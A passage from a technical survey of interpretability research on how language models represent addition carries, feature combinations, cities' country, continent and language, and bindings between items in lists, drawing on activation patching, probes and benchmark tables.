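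Linear probes could nevertheless read the carries from the same model's activity, with similar accuracy across layers. Dalton's possible reasons for the failed patches are a distributed or non-linear code, the wrong location, poor optimization and the wrong choice of variable. A non-linear code can't by itself explain why copying the whole activity failed, because a complete copy transfers information in any format. But the copy may also transfer other information that makes the rest of the answer wrong, so this experiment doesn't settle the matter either.

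The models may also add without a separate carry. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, a curve that winds around as the numbers increase. The paper proposes that the models add two numbers by combining their positions on the helix, much as one adds hours on a clock. On a dial with 100 marks, turning 17 marks and then another 25 ends at 42, without a step that checks whether the ones digits add up to more than 9. Interventions on the helix strongly affected the models' answers. If this account is right, the causal model with a carry predicts the correct sums but is wrong about how the models compute them.

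Other work suggests that models handle each digit separately. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) identified groups of neurons for the ones, tens and hundreds digits, and tested whether patching one group also updates the next digit. For example, it patched the tens group from 347 + 482 = 829 into 347 + 231 = 578. The result should be 528 if only the tens digit changes, and 628 if the patch also carries into the hundreds. According to Dalton, such patches did not adjust the carries properly. This fits either a model that computes the carry outside these groups or one that has no carry variable.

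A model that writes its answer from left to right also has to predict the carry before it reaches the column that produces it. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) proposes that models guess the carry by looking only one column ahead, and finds that this rule accounts for their errors when adding many numbers. But for two-digit sums, looking one column ahead always gives the correct carry, so the rule can't explain the benchmark's results.

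The errors of larger models suggest that they calculate approximately. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) finds that most mistakes on long sums come from misaligned columns or from wrong carries where two digits add up to exactly 9 or 10. Together, these made up 88% of the errors of Claude Opus 4.1, 63% of those of GPT-5 and 92% of those of Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model that estimates a column's sum and compares it with a threshold would probably make wrong carries near that threshold, although answers alone can't confirm that these models work this way.

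The helix is the best-supported alternative because it has successful interventions behind it, but the evidence is not yet decisive. The benchmark's results are enough to reject a carry that lies in a few fixed directions at the tested tokens, but not a carry elsewhere in the network.

### Combinations that a probe can read

A linear probe can read the carry even if the network never computes it, so probes can succeed where patches fail to move the carry. Suppose an activation contains the sizes of the two ones digits along two separate directions. A probe that adds them and checks whether the total exceeds 9.5 classifies every carry correctly. The probe's threshold supplies the interaction between the digits, which the activation does not contain. Patching along the probe's direction would then move the sum of the ones digits instead of the carry. In the example of 17 + 25 and 30 + 47, this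 would give 37 rather than 32.

An exclusive-or is harder to read with a linear probe. If two yes-or-no properties have separate directions and nothing else in the activation depends on them, a linear probe for "exactly one of the two is true" can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly. If a probe does better, some part of the activation depends on the combination of the two properties.

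In a 2024 post on the Alignment Forum, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Sam Marks reported that such probes work surprisingly well. Marks had set out to disprove a suggestion by the researcher Rohin Shah that models represent the exclusive-or of properties even when there is no obvious use for it. The test sentences were statements about cities. Half began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:", and half contained the word "not". In layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B, a linear probe could detect almost perfectly whether a sentence either began with "Alice:" or contained "not", but not both. This also held for other arbitrary pairs of properties, such as those in texts that ended with "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed".

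Marks repeated the test after shuffling the model's weights. Probes could still detect the two separate properties, but the probe for their exclusive-or no longer beat the 75% accuracy possible without an interaction. The combined signal must therefore come from something the model learned in training. The signal was also weak. The separate properties appeared in the first and third principal components of the activity, while the exclusive-or appeared only from about the sixth onwards.

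One reply to the post suggests that the exclusive-or of two properties could be a side effect of how the model detects them. If the same attention heads help detect both properties, they have less capacity for one when the other is present, so they represent it slightly differently. In the additive account of an activation, this adds a small vector c for the combination to the vectors for the two properties. Even a very short c is readable if it is consistent and points outside the plane of the other two vectors.

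Another explanation is that the signal is a by-product of computing something else. If true is coded as 1 and false as 0, the exclusive-or of A and B equals A + B − 2(A and B). If a model has separate directions for A, B and "A and B", a probe can therefore read the exclusive-or without the model doing any further computation. This applies to the carry in the table of ones digits above, where a carry occurs only if the first digit is 7 and the second is 5. If a network computed this carry, a probe could also read whether exactly one of the digits had its larger value, which is useless for addition.

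The effect may not be universal. In a different model, one commenter got above 90% accuracy for each of two properties but at most 75% for their exclusive-or, and called the result preliminary. Another found accuracy above 75% in Pythia-70M only in the last layer at one stage of training. A reply also proves that the number of dimensions needed to read every exclusive-or of n properties, including those of three or more, grows exponentially with n. By that bound, the 5,120 dimensions of LLaMA-2-13B's residual stream could not hold all of them for 25 properties.

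These experiments show that an interaction inside an activation can be real and easy to read, but its function is unknown because none of them changed the combined signal to see whether the model's output would change too. To test whether later layers use the signal, a researcher would have to reverse only the vector c and leave the vectors for the two separate properties unchanged.

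## Country, continent and language of a city

A researcher can write a sum with any combination of carry and tens digits, but real cities don't cover every combination of country, continent and language. Replacing Berlin with Vienna changes the country but not the language, while replacing it with Tokyo changes the country, language and continent. No replacement changes the continent but keeps the country, because all of Germany is in Europe. Real cities therefore can't provide a fully crossed dataset for testing whether a language model stores a city's country separately from its continent.

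### Combinations that no city provides

With Toronto as the base city, there are examples for six of the eight combinations:

| | English (original) | Another language |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, North America (both original) | Vancouver | Montreal |
| Another country, North America | Chicago | Mexico City |
| Another country, another continent | Sydney | Tokyo |
| Canada, another continent | none | none |

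Country is nested in continent, which means that, with a few exceptions, each country occurs with only one continent. Russia is an exception, since Moscow is in Europe and Vladivostok is in Asia. But an estimate based on the exceptions would apply only to those countries.

If A stands for country and B for continent in the two-factor formula, real cities provide three of the four cells. They yield two differences:

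- Y(+,+) − Y(−,+) = 2(a + c), the effect of changing the country within a continent
- Y(−,+) − Y(−,−) = 2(b − c), the further effect of changing the continent as well

As with changing one factor at a time, neither difference separates c from a main effect, but here nobody can write the missing prompt.

Nesting also makes it ambiguous how to split an activation into country and continent parts. Suppose one number in a component's output averages 7 for French cities, 5 for German, 1 for Japanese and 3 for Korean, so the overall mean is 4. One description gives Europe +2 and Asia −2, then adds +1 for France and Korea and −1 for Germany and Japan. Another has no continent part and gives France +3, Germany +1, Japan −3 and Korea −1. Both descriptions fit the averages exactly. Statisticians usually choose the first by requiring the country parts to average zero within each continent, but this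 convention is not evidence for or against a separate continent signal in the network.

A patch can still create a combination inside the network that no real prompt has. If certain directions hold the continent, copying their values from Tokyo into Paris should produce a city that is in France and in Asia. There is no natural activity to compare the patched activity with, so a researcher can only check the result by asking the patched model questions about the city.

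### A test for change and a test for isolation

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built the RAVEL benchmark from such questions. It covers five types of entity: cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each of its 3,552 cities has a country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone. Some prompts need an attribute to complete them ("Paris is in the continent of"), and others only include the entity's name ("Tokyo is a large city").

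The benchmark gives each patch two scores:

- Cause is the share of questions about the target attribute for which the answer changes to the counterfactual entity's value.
- Isolation is the share of questions about other attributes for which the answer stays correct for the base entity.

The disentanglement score is the average of the two. The next table shows why both are needed. In it, the base city is Paris, the target attribute is country, and the patch comes from the prompt "Tokyo is in the continent of".

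| Question about Paris | Patch moves only the country | Patch moves the whole city | Patch moves the counterfactual's answer | Patch does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Japan | Japan | Asia | France |
| Continent | Europe | Asia | Asia | Europe |
| Language | French | Japanese | Asia | French |

Moving the whole city passes the test for change but fails both tests for isolation, and doing nothing does the reverse. Each would score about 50%, so only scores well above 50% are evidence of a separate country variable. The counterfactual prompt asks about the continent because, if it asked about the country, its own answer would be "Japan", the same confound as in the sums 17 + 75 and 11 + 71.

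Huang and colleagues tested Llama2-7B by patching the residual stream at the last token of the entity's name. Copying the whole vector scored 40.5% on new entities and 39.5% on new prompt wordings, which is worse than doing nothing. The whole-vector patch is the same whichever attribute is the target, so its average cause and isolation scores are the shares of answers that match the counterfactual entity and the base entity, respectively. These shares add up to about 81%, so roughly a fifth of the answers matched neither entity. The patch probably mixed the two entities, because earlier tokens of the name still belonged to the base entity.

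Sparse autoencoder features scored 48.6% on new entities, a mask on the vector's own dimensions 52.2%, and DAS 56.5%. Ordinary DAS learns only to change the target attribute. Huang and colleagues therefore introduced multi-task DAS, which adds a penalty to the training loss when answers about other attributes change. It scored 60.1%, the highest of all the methods. The separate scores for new cities show what the penalty does:

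| Method | Continent: cause | Continent: isolation | Country: cause | Country: isolation | Language: cause | Language: isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder features | 15.2 | 82.5 | 70.0 | 40.4 | 5.0 | 91.8 |
| DAS | 86.4 | 67.3 | 83.8 | 30.1 | 74.0 | 36.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 69.2 | 92.1 | 65.6 | 82.7 | 51.7 | 86.4 |

DAS finds directions that change the country in 84% of cases but usually change other facts too. The penalty raises the isolation score from 30% to 83% but lowers the cause score from 84% to 66%. The autoencoder's patch almost never changes the language, so its isolation score of 92% for language is misleading on its own.

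The attributes also became easier to separate in later layers. For the country directions found by multi-task DAS, isolation rose from about 50% in layer 8 to 80% in layer 16.

### The 2025 version

Mueller and colleagues included the country, continent and language of cities in their benchmark. In their causal model, the city determines three separate variables, and the question determines which of them becomes the answer. Half of the counterfactual prompts ask about a different attribute from the base prompt. The others are Wikipedia sentences that mention a city but contain no question, so there is no answer for a patch to copy.

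Half of the base prompts are about the target attribute, so the answer should change, and half are about another attribute, so it should not. A patch that does nothing therefore again scores about 50%, as does one that moves the whole city. Gemma-2 answered 70.5% of the questions correctly and Llama-3.1 answered 66.5%, and the benchmark drops the rest. The table gives interchange intervention accuracy in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses.

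| Method | Gemma-2: continent | Gemma-2: country | Gemma-2: language | Llama-3.1: continent | Llama-3.1: country | Llama-3.1: language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 (85) | 57 (67) | 62 (70) | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |
| Mask on own dimensions | 66 (71) | 53 (65) | 54 (58) | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) |
| Mask on principal components | 63 (70) | 47 (53) | 50 (56) | 62 (74) | 48 (54) | 53 (57) |
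| Mask on autoencoder features | 64 (72) | 49 (56) | 53 (59) | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 55 (57) |
| Whole vector | 48 (62) | 49 (57) | 45 (56) | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 47 (57) |

Patching the whole vector can score below 50% because, in late layers, the final token's vector also contains the counterfactual's question or answer. The patched model may then answer "Asia" when asked for a country, which is wrong in both halves of the test.

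DAS scores clearly above 50% for continent. For country, its average of 57% in Gemma-2 is weak evidence that it beats 50%, but the best layer's 67% is more convincing. DAS did best on country in layers 18 and 19 with counterfactuals that asked about another attribute. Its scores were generally lower with the Wikipedia sentences.

### Why country might be hardest

Country has the lowest average for DAS and for all three masks, in both models. The whole vector in Gemma-2 scores highest on country, although Mueller and colleagues write that country has the lowest average for all five methods.

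One explanation is that the network works out the continent and language partly from the country. Changing France to Japan should then also change Europe to Asia and French to Japanese. The isolation test would count these changes as failures, even though the patch had moved the right variable. Changing the continent would not have to affect the country. If this is right, country should be hardest and continent easiest, as in the table.

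The 2024 results for DAS have the same asymmetry. Changing the continent left the other attributes unchanged 67% of the time, compared with 30% for changing the country. Patching the directions for any city attribute also tended to change the continent and the time zone. But Llama2-7B can't always derive the continent from the country after the patched layer, because then no patch could change one and keep the other, and multi-task DAS did so fairly often.

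Dependence explains the gap between country and language less well. In Llama2-7B, the cause and isolation scores averaged 57% for country and 55% for language with DAS, and 74% and 69% with multi-task DAS. Language was therefore harder than country, although the facts about the world were the same. The 2024 isolation test also included coordinates and time zones, which may have affected which of the two scored lower.

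Attributes that are barely correlated in the real world can also be hard to separate. Huang and colleagues chose latitude and longitude as the least correlated pair of city attributes, but these were among the hardest to separate, as were country and language. Both coordinates are numbers, so the network may represent them similarly. Language and continent could be separated, although they are related in the real world.

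Part of continent's advantage may come from chance. The 2024 data has six continents and 158 countries, so two random cities share a continent much more often than a country. The benchmark doesn't report how often its test pairs share either one, but suppose a quarter shared a continent and a twentieth shared a country. A patch that did nothing would then score 62.5% for continent and 52.5% for country. With those shares, the 64% for autoencoder features on continent would look no better than chance, but chance could not account for the whole 18-point gap between continent and country with DAS in Gemma-2.

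A more direct test would measure isolation separately for each pair of attributes, using only pairs of cities that differ in both attributes. Patching the country from Vienna into Berlin can't show whether the patch also changes the continent, because the answer is "Europe" either way.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

In Llama-3.1, country lagged less under the non-linear extensions of DAS that Arad and colleagues report. The simpler extension averaged 84% for continent, 70% for country and 72% for language, and country and language each reached 79% at their best layers. But scores from such flexible mappings are only weak evidence about the network itself.

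*From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes each activation by the region of activation space it falls in and its position within that region. The method learns the regions without labels, then trains a mask to select the relevant ones. At the best layers of Gemma-2, it scored 86% for continent, 60% for country and 64% for language. Using only the centers of the regions gave almost the same scores (86%, 59% and 64%), but reduced the score for answer position in multiple-choice questions from 80% to 39%. Facts about cities therefore seem to depend on which region an activation falls in, while the answer position depends on where the activation lies within the region.

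Newer sparse autoencoders score higher than the one from 2024. *AbsTopK* (2025) describes a version of the benchmark for sparse autoencoders in which probes select the features to patch. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports disentanglement scores of 73 to 75%, with cause at about 70% and isolation at about 77%. Patching these features therefore changes the target attribute as well as leaving others alone, though the scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier 48.6% because the setups differ.

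In *HyperDAS* (2025), a second trained network chooses which tokens to patch. The method outperformed multi-task DAS in Llama-3-8B. A variant that blended several tokens with learned weights reached about 94%, but it failed entirely when each base token had to be matched with one counterfactual token, so the 94% is poor evidence that an attribute is stored at a particular token.

High isolation can also hide the loss of the target attribute. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) used multi-task DAS to isolate language in Llama-3.1, and the resulting patch gave the right answer on only 14.3% of held-out pairs. They then looked for groups of cities within which patches worked in both directions. English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities formed groups with about 98% accuracy, but patches between languages mostly failed. They conclude that the method kept other attributes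 unchanged by discarding much of the language information.

The 98% is even weaker evidence than it seems, because a patch with no effect would also succeed within each group. If two cities share a language, patching the language should change nothing. In the 2024 benchmark, multi-task DAS had a similar problem with new wordings of the prompts, scoring 90% on isolation for language but only 20% on cause.

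Muratore and Mathis build the isolation requirement into the training target, which changes the answer only if the prompt asks about the target attribute.

### Filling the empty cells

Some pairs of attributes can be crossed with real cities. Chicago, Mexico City, London and Madrid cover every combination of two languages and two continents:

| | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| North America | Chicago | Mexico City |
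| Europe | London | Madrid |

Every cell has a different country, so a component that passes on only the country could produce an interaction between language and continent. Adding Toronto and Dublin would vary the country within two of the cells, which would help to distinguish such a component from one that combines language and continent. The dataset is also limited to languages spoken on several continents, and results for English and Spanish may not hold for others.

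An invented city can be given any combination of country, continent and language. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) generated 500 city names, kept 219 after checking them, and randomly assigned those to invented countries. *SynthWorlds* (2025) uses fictional names for real types of entity, such as cities and universities. Names from both studies could be used in a crossed version of the benchmark, though neither study tests whether patches can separate a city's attributes.

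A model has no stored facts about an invented city, so the prompt would have to state the city's country, continent and language. The experiment would then measure how the model uses facts from the prompt instead of how it recalls facts learned in training. Training the model on the invented facts first would preserve recall, but it would change the network under study, and the new facts might not be stored in the same way as those from ordinary training.

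A researcher could also state false attributes for real cities, such as that Paris is in Asia. This keeps the familiar name, but the prompt conflicts with what the model has learned. If the researcher keeps only the prompts where the model answers according to the false premise, the results apply only to cases where context overrides memory. If a prompt describes several cities, the model must also match each fact to its city, which it doesn't need to do when recalling a single city's country.

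## Names, positions and pointers in lists of linked items

Binding means matching each fact to the right item when a text describes several, such as people or cities. A 2023 account splits a model's activity at a word into two factors, the word's content and a label for the pair it belongs to. In later experiments with longer lists, models combined three signals to look up an item's partner.

### Content vectors and binding vectors

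In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) used prompts which state, for example, that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand, and then ask which city Bob lives in. They proposed that the model attaches one label to both "Alice" and "France" and another to both "Bob" and "Thailand". It would then answer the question by finding the country with the same label as "Bob".

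Two swap tests in LLaMA-30B support this. In one, researchers replaced the activity at "France" with the activity at the first country in another prompt, say Italy, and left the activity at the other words of the description unchanged. The model then placed Alice in the new country's capital and still placed Bob in Bangkok. The activity at "Alice" must therefore contain something that matches whichever country is in the first pair, rather than specifying France.

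The other test concerned location in the text. LLaMA's rotary position encoding rotates the queries and keys in each attention head by an angle that depends on the token's position. Feng and Steinhardt altered this angle, which changed a word's apparent position but not its activity. Swapping the apparent positions of the two countries, or of the two people, hardly affected the answers, so the label must be in the activity itself.

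If the label is a vector added to the word's content, the activity at a country's token is

h(country, place) ≈ f(country) + b(place)

Here f is the content vector, b is the binding vector, and the place is the first or second pair. The equation has the same form as the additive account of names and positions in GPT-2's heads. To estimate the difference between the two binding vectors, Feng and Steinhardt averaged the activity over 500 samples:

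Δ = average h at the second country − average h at the first country

Since the choice of countries does not depend on position, the content vectors cancel and only b(second) − b(first) remains. Adding Δ at the first country and subtracting it at the second should swap the labels, so that the model places Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. They estimated another difference for the people's names in the same way. The table gives the share of answers that match the original pairs, corrected for the model's general preference for some answers.

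| Labels exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Countries and people | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Either exchange reverses the answers, and doing both restores them. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

These four conditions form a crossed design, so we can apply the two-factor formula. For the first person, the coefficients for the countries' labels and the people's labels are both 0.005, and the interaction is 0.49. The effect on the output is almost a pure exclusive-or, even though the labels add to the content inside each activation. We would expect this if the model checks whether two labels match, because neither label alone determines whether they do.

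Vectors estimated from one kind of prompt also work in others. Feng and Steinhardt removed the binding vectors from prompts about capitals and inserted vectors from other tasks. Accuracy was 0.80 with vectors from prompts about favorite foods and 0.71 with vectors from prompts about colored shapes, compared with 0.88 for the capitals task's own vectors and 0.31 for random ones. Each prompt had three pairs, so a random guess would be right a third of the time. New labels made by combining old ones also worked, as long as the two labels in a prompt were far enough apart.

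One exception was a fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter model given multiple-choice prompts that listed the options before the text to be classified. It seemed to store each option's letter directly in the activity at the end of that option. Copying the activity at two identical tokens from a prompt with the letters swapped was enough to reverse most answers. A shared label could not explain this, because the labels at those tokens should have been the same in both prompts.

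### From labels to places in a list

The vector Δ contains everything that consistently differs between the second pair and the first, so the label might be the pair's place in the list. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) proposed an account of this kind in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model answers a question about what a character believes a container holds. On their account, the model numbers the characters, containers and drinks by order of appearance. It uses the numbers of the character and container in the question to find the number of the right drink, and then uses that number to find the drink.

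They tested the last step in Llama-3-70B by patching the final token. In the example, the base story mentions beer first and coffee second, and the correct answer is coffee. The counterfactual story reverses the order of the characters and objects and replaces the drinks, so the correct answer is tea, which is mentioned first. Patching any layer from 34 to 52 changed the model's answer from coffee to beer, which is neither story's correct answer. Patching after layer 56 changed it to tea. The final token therefore carries the answer's position in the list at layers 34 to 52, and the drink itself after layer 56.

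Each test used 80 stories with only two characters each, so the patches could only test the positions "first" and "second". A model that can tell two positions apart may not be able to tell positions apart in a list of twenty.

### Position, partner and pointer

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested longer lists and added two hypotheses to the positional one. Each hypothesis is a causal model with one internal variable, which the language model holds at the final token just before it retrieves the answer.

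- Positional mechanism: the variable is the place in the list of the group that the question is about. The model retrieves the answer from that place.
- Lexical mechanism: the variable is the item named in the question. The model retrieves that item's partner.
- Reflexive mechanism: the variable is a pointer to the answer. The model follows it to the same word in the text.

A pointer to the answer is useful because attention only reaches back to earlier tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the activity at "tea" can include Tim's name, which helps the model answer "What does Tim love?" But the activity at "Tim" cannot include "tea", so a search for "tea" would not find Tim. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model can instead store a pointer to "Tim" at "tea", retrieve it when the question mentions tea, and follow it back to "Tim".

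Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed pairs of prompts for which these hypotheses predict different answers:

| Place | Base prompt | Counterfactual prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann – ale | Joe – ale |
| 2 | Joe – jam | Ann – pie |
| 3 | Pete – pie | Pete – jam |
| 4 | Tim – tea | Tim – tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Answer | tea | pie |

They copied the whole residual stream at the final token from the counterfactual run into the base run.

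| What the patched activity holds | Value in the counterfactual | Answer after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| The place of the group | second | jam |
| The item in the question | Ann | ale |
| A pointer to the answer | pie | pie |
| None of these | – | tea |

Ann is second in the counterfactual, so her position gives "jam", the second item in the base prompt. Her name gives "ale", her partner in the base prompt. The pointer leads to "pie", which is still in the list but now belongs to Pete. This pair of prompts is informative, as defined for the multiple-choice questions, because all four answers differ.

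### A pointer or the answer itself

One confound remains, because "pie" is also the answer to the counterfactual prompt. The model would output "pie" even if the patch carried the finished answer instead of a pointer.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore built a second dataset in which the counterfactual's answer does not occur in the base prompt. For example, Ann loves cod in the counterfactual, but cod does not appear in the base prompt. If the component carried the answer itself, the model would say "cod", whereas a pointer to "cod" would have no target in the base prompt.

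They ran this test on Gemma-2 2B with questions about the first item in each group, where the reflexive mechanism is strongest. The model did not give the absent answer when they patched the last layer before retrieval, but it did when they patched one layer later. The second result matters because a general tendency to avoid words missing from the text would have produced the first result without any pointer. Blocking attention from the final token to the target word led to the same conclusion, since it stopped the model from giving the pointed-to answer at the earlier layer but not at the later one.

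Further attention blocking showed that the model can construct a lexical signal from the question alone but needs the list to get a pointer. When the reflexive mechanism was needed, blocking attention from the word in the question to its earlier mention and the token after it reduced accuracy to 6%. When the lexical mechanism could do the job, blocking attention from that word to every item in the list left accuracy at 90%.

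### Lists of twenty items

The experiments used ten kinds of prompt and nine models from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, ranging from 2 to 72 billion parameters. Most prompts had three items per group, such as a musician, a style of music and an instrument, and the question could ask for any of the three.

With 20 groups in the list, position determined most answers only near the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounted for about 20% of answers in Gemma-2 2B. Many of the other answers in the middle matched none of the three predictions but clustered around the position that the patch had transferred. If the patch transferred the tenth position, the model might answer with the item from the ninth or eleventh group. The positional signal is therefore still present in the middle of the list, but it is imprecise.

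The model relies more on pointers and the lexical signal where the position signal is imprecise, and the balance between them depends on which item the question asks for. It relied mainly on pointers when the answer was the first item in its group, mainly on the lexical signal when the answer was the last, and on both when the answer was in the middle. This fits the explanation based on the direction of attention.

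Longer lists also make longer prompts, so prompt length could have caused the blurring. To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded shorter lists with neutral sentences until they were as long as a list of 20 groups. The pattern still depended mostly on the number of groups. But with about 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal almost disappeared in the first half of the list, except for the first group, and the lexical signal weakened too.

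### Three indices in every combination

To measure how the signals combine, Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested them in every combination. Let i_P, i_L and i_R be the places in the base prompt that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to. In the example with Ann and Tim, these are 2, 1 and 3. Each index can take 20 values, giving 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 combinations. The researchers ran 150 interventions for each combination, 1.2 million in total, and averaged the model's probabilities over the 20 candidate answers.

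They then fitted an equation for the logit of the candidate at place i:

Y_i = w_pos · N(i | i_P, σ(i_P)²) + w_lex[i_L] · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref[i_R] · 1{i = i_R}

The first term is a bell curve centered on i_P, so the positional signal also supports neighboring places. Its width σ is a quadratic function of i_P/n, where n is the number of groups, so the curve can be wider in the middle of the list. The other two terms each raise the logit of one candidate by an amount that depends on that candidate's place. There are 44 parameters: 20 lexical weights, 20 reflexive weights, one positional weight and three for the width. A softmax over the 20 logits gives the predicted probabilities.

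In an invented example with four candidates, the positional signal adds 1, 2, 1 and 0.1 to the logits of ale, jam, pie and tea. The lexical signal adds 3 to ale, and the reflexive signal adds 1 to pie. The logits are then 4, 2, 2 and 0.1, which give probabilities of about 77%, 10%, 10% and 2%. The model would usually answer "ale", but part of ale's lead comes from the positional signal, which peaks at its neighbor, jam.

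The measure of fit is one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For a predicted distribution p, an observed distribution q and their average m, this is

similarity = 1 − ½ KL(p ‖ m) − ½ KL(q ‖ m)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence with logarithms to base 2. The similarity is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that do not overlap. The table shows the results for Gemma-2 2B on the music prompts.

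| Equation | Answer is first in its group | Answer is second | Answer is third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three signals | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All three, with position limited to one place | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Without the positional signal | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without the lexical signal | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive signal | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Position alone, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
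| Position alone, limited to one place | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every candidate | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full equation averages 0.95. The purely positional account, which puts all its probability on one position, averages 0.44, worse than the 0.50 of a uniform guess.

That comparison understates the importance of position, because a prediction that puts all its probability on one candidate fits badly whenever the real distribution is spread out. Position alone averages a fit of 0.76 when its prediction can spread to neighboring places, so about three fifths of the improvement from 0.44 to 0.95 comes from blurring the positional signal. The rest comes from the lexical and reflexive signals, which are still necessary because dropping the one that suits the question lowers the fit to 0.75 or 0.69.

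In Qwen2.5 7B, the full equation also scored 0.92 to 0.94 on these prompts. All these scores are for probabilities averaged over 150 interventions, so they do not measure how well the equation predicts a single answer.

### Where the signals fail to add

No term in the equation depends on more than one of the three indices, but the measured logits show interactions between them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues fixed the positional index at 6 and the reflexive index at 14, and moved the lexical index along the list. The lexical signal became stronger and the positional signal weaker when the lexical index was near the positional index. The lexical signal became weaker when its index was near the reflexive index. The lexical and positional signals did not affect each other when their indices were far apart.

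The bell curve raises the logits near place 6, so a taller lexical peak there is not enough to show an interaction. If one signal weakens another, that is better evidence, because the equation adds the same lexical weight for a given place wherever the other two indices are, and so cannot make one signal suppress another.

An equation without interactions can still reach 0.95 when the signals clearly interact in a minority of combinations, because most of the 8,000 combinations place the signals far apart. The lexical and positional indices are within two places of each other in 23.5% of combinations. In natural questions, unlike in these patches, all three signals normally point to the same group. In a separate test, Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional signal agree with either the lexical or the reflexive one, and the model then almost always chose the item both signals pointed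 to.

In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) looked for two of the signals inside individual attention heads of Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B. Their prompts listed nine objects and the boxes that contain them. For each head, they averaged the products of query and key vectors over cases where a property matched, and subtracted the average over cases where it didn't. The result shows which directions the head uses to compare that property.

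In Llama, order in the list usually took up two or three directions, and the object's identity took up nine or ten. Swapping either the order part or the object part of two boxes' keys moved some attention from the correct box to the other, and swapping both parts moved most of it. This suggests that the same heads carry separate positional and lexical signals.

Lee and colleagues also divided attention scores before the softmax into an order part, an object part and an unexplained remainder, which add up to the score by construction. The softmax is one place where signals that add could begin to interact, because it fixes the total attention, so more for one candidate leaves less for the others. But Gur-Arieh and colleagues found interactions in the model's output logits, and neither study traces these to a particular step.

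Patching a whole token can also move more than one binding. *Slot Machines* (2026) reports that a single token can hold information about several entities, although later computations can't always use all of it.

### Position encodings in 22 models

All nine models in the 2025 study apply a rotary encoding in every attention layer. Many newer models vary the encoding between layers or leave it out of some. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) asked whether these differences affect which signal dominates. They tested 13 models with a standard rotary encoding throughout and nine hybrids from the Gemma-3, Gemma-4, Command R7B and SmolLM3 families. For each of 29 combinations of prompt and question, they used lists of 20 groups and 1,000 pairs of prompts.

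They assigned each answer after a patch to one mechanism, or counted it as "unknown" or "no effect". The positional ratio is then

r = P / (L + R)

where P, L and R are the shares of positional, lexical and reflexive answers. The table gives the extremes, the two models closest to the boundary, and two models with many unclassified answers. Shares are in percent.

| Model | Encoding | P | L | R | Unknown | No effect | Ratio |
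|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | rotary | 46.0 | 8.4 | 16.4 | 21.9 | 7.3 | 1.85 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | rotary | 24.1 | 23.1 | 17.4 | 27.4 | 8.0 | 0.59 |
| Command R7B | hybrid | 21.8 | 23.8 | 17.5 | 30.8 | 6.1 | 0.53 |
| SmolLM3 3B | hybrid | 18.6 | 16.1 | 21.9 | 40.6 | 2.7 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-4 12B | hybrid | 12.7 | 15.1 | 25.4 | 6.5 | 40.3 | 0.31 |
| Gemma-4 2B | hybrid | 17.1 | 33.1 | 28.0 | 18.8 | 3.0 | 0.28 |

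Every rotary model has a ratio of at least 0.59, and every hybrid has a ratio of at most 0.53. Position has the largest single share in all 13 rotary models and in none of the hybrids. In nine of those 13, however, lexical and reflexive answers together outnumber positional ones.

The complete separation of the 22 models is weaker evidence than 22 independent results would be, because models from the same family share much of their design and training. There are only eight families, four in each group. If the families' order were random, all four rotary families would rank highest in one case out of 70. The hybrids also differ from the others in age, training data and attention span, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the encoding.

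### The same model trained three ways

For a controlled test, Enouen and Galhotra used models that Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had trained for *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*. Qiao and colleagues studied models that alternate full-attention layers, which can attend to the whole text, with layers that use less compute. They found that the full-attention layers do most of the long-range retrieval, and they removed the position encoding from those layers to help them learn it.

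The three designs each have 665 million parameters. The first uses full attention and a rotary encoding in every layer. The second alternates full-attention layers with layers that reach back only 128 tokens, and keeps the rotary encoding in all of them. The third has the same alternating layers but omits the rotary encoding from the full-attention layers. Training used 100 billion tokens at a context length of 16,000 tokens, followed by 5 billion at 32,000. The shares below are for the 16,000-token context length.

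| Design | P | L | R | Unknown | Ratio | Ratio after longer training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
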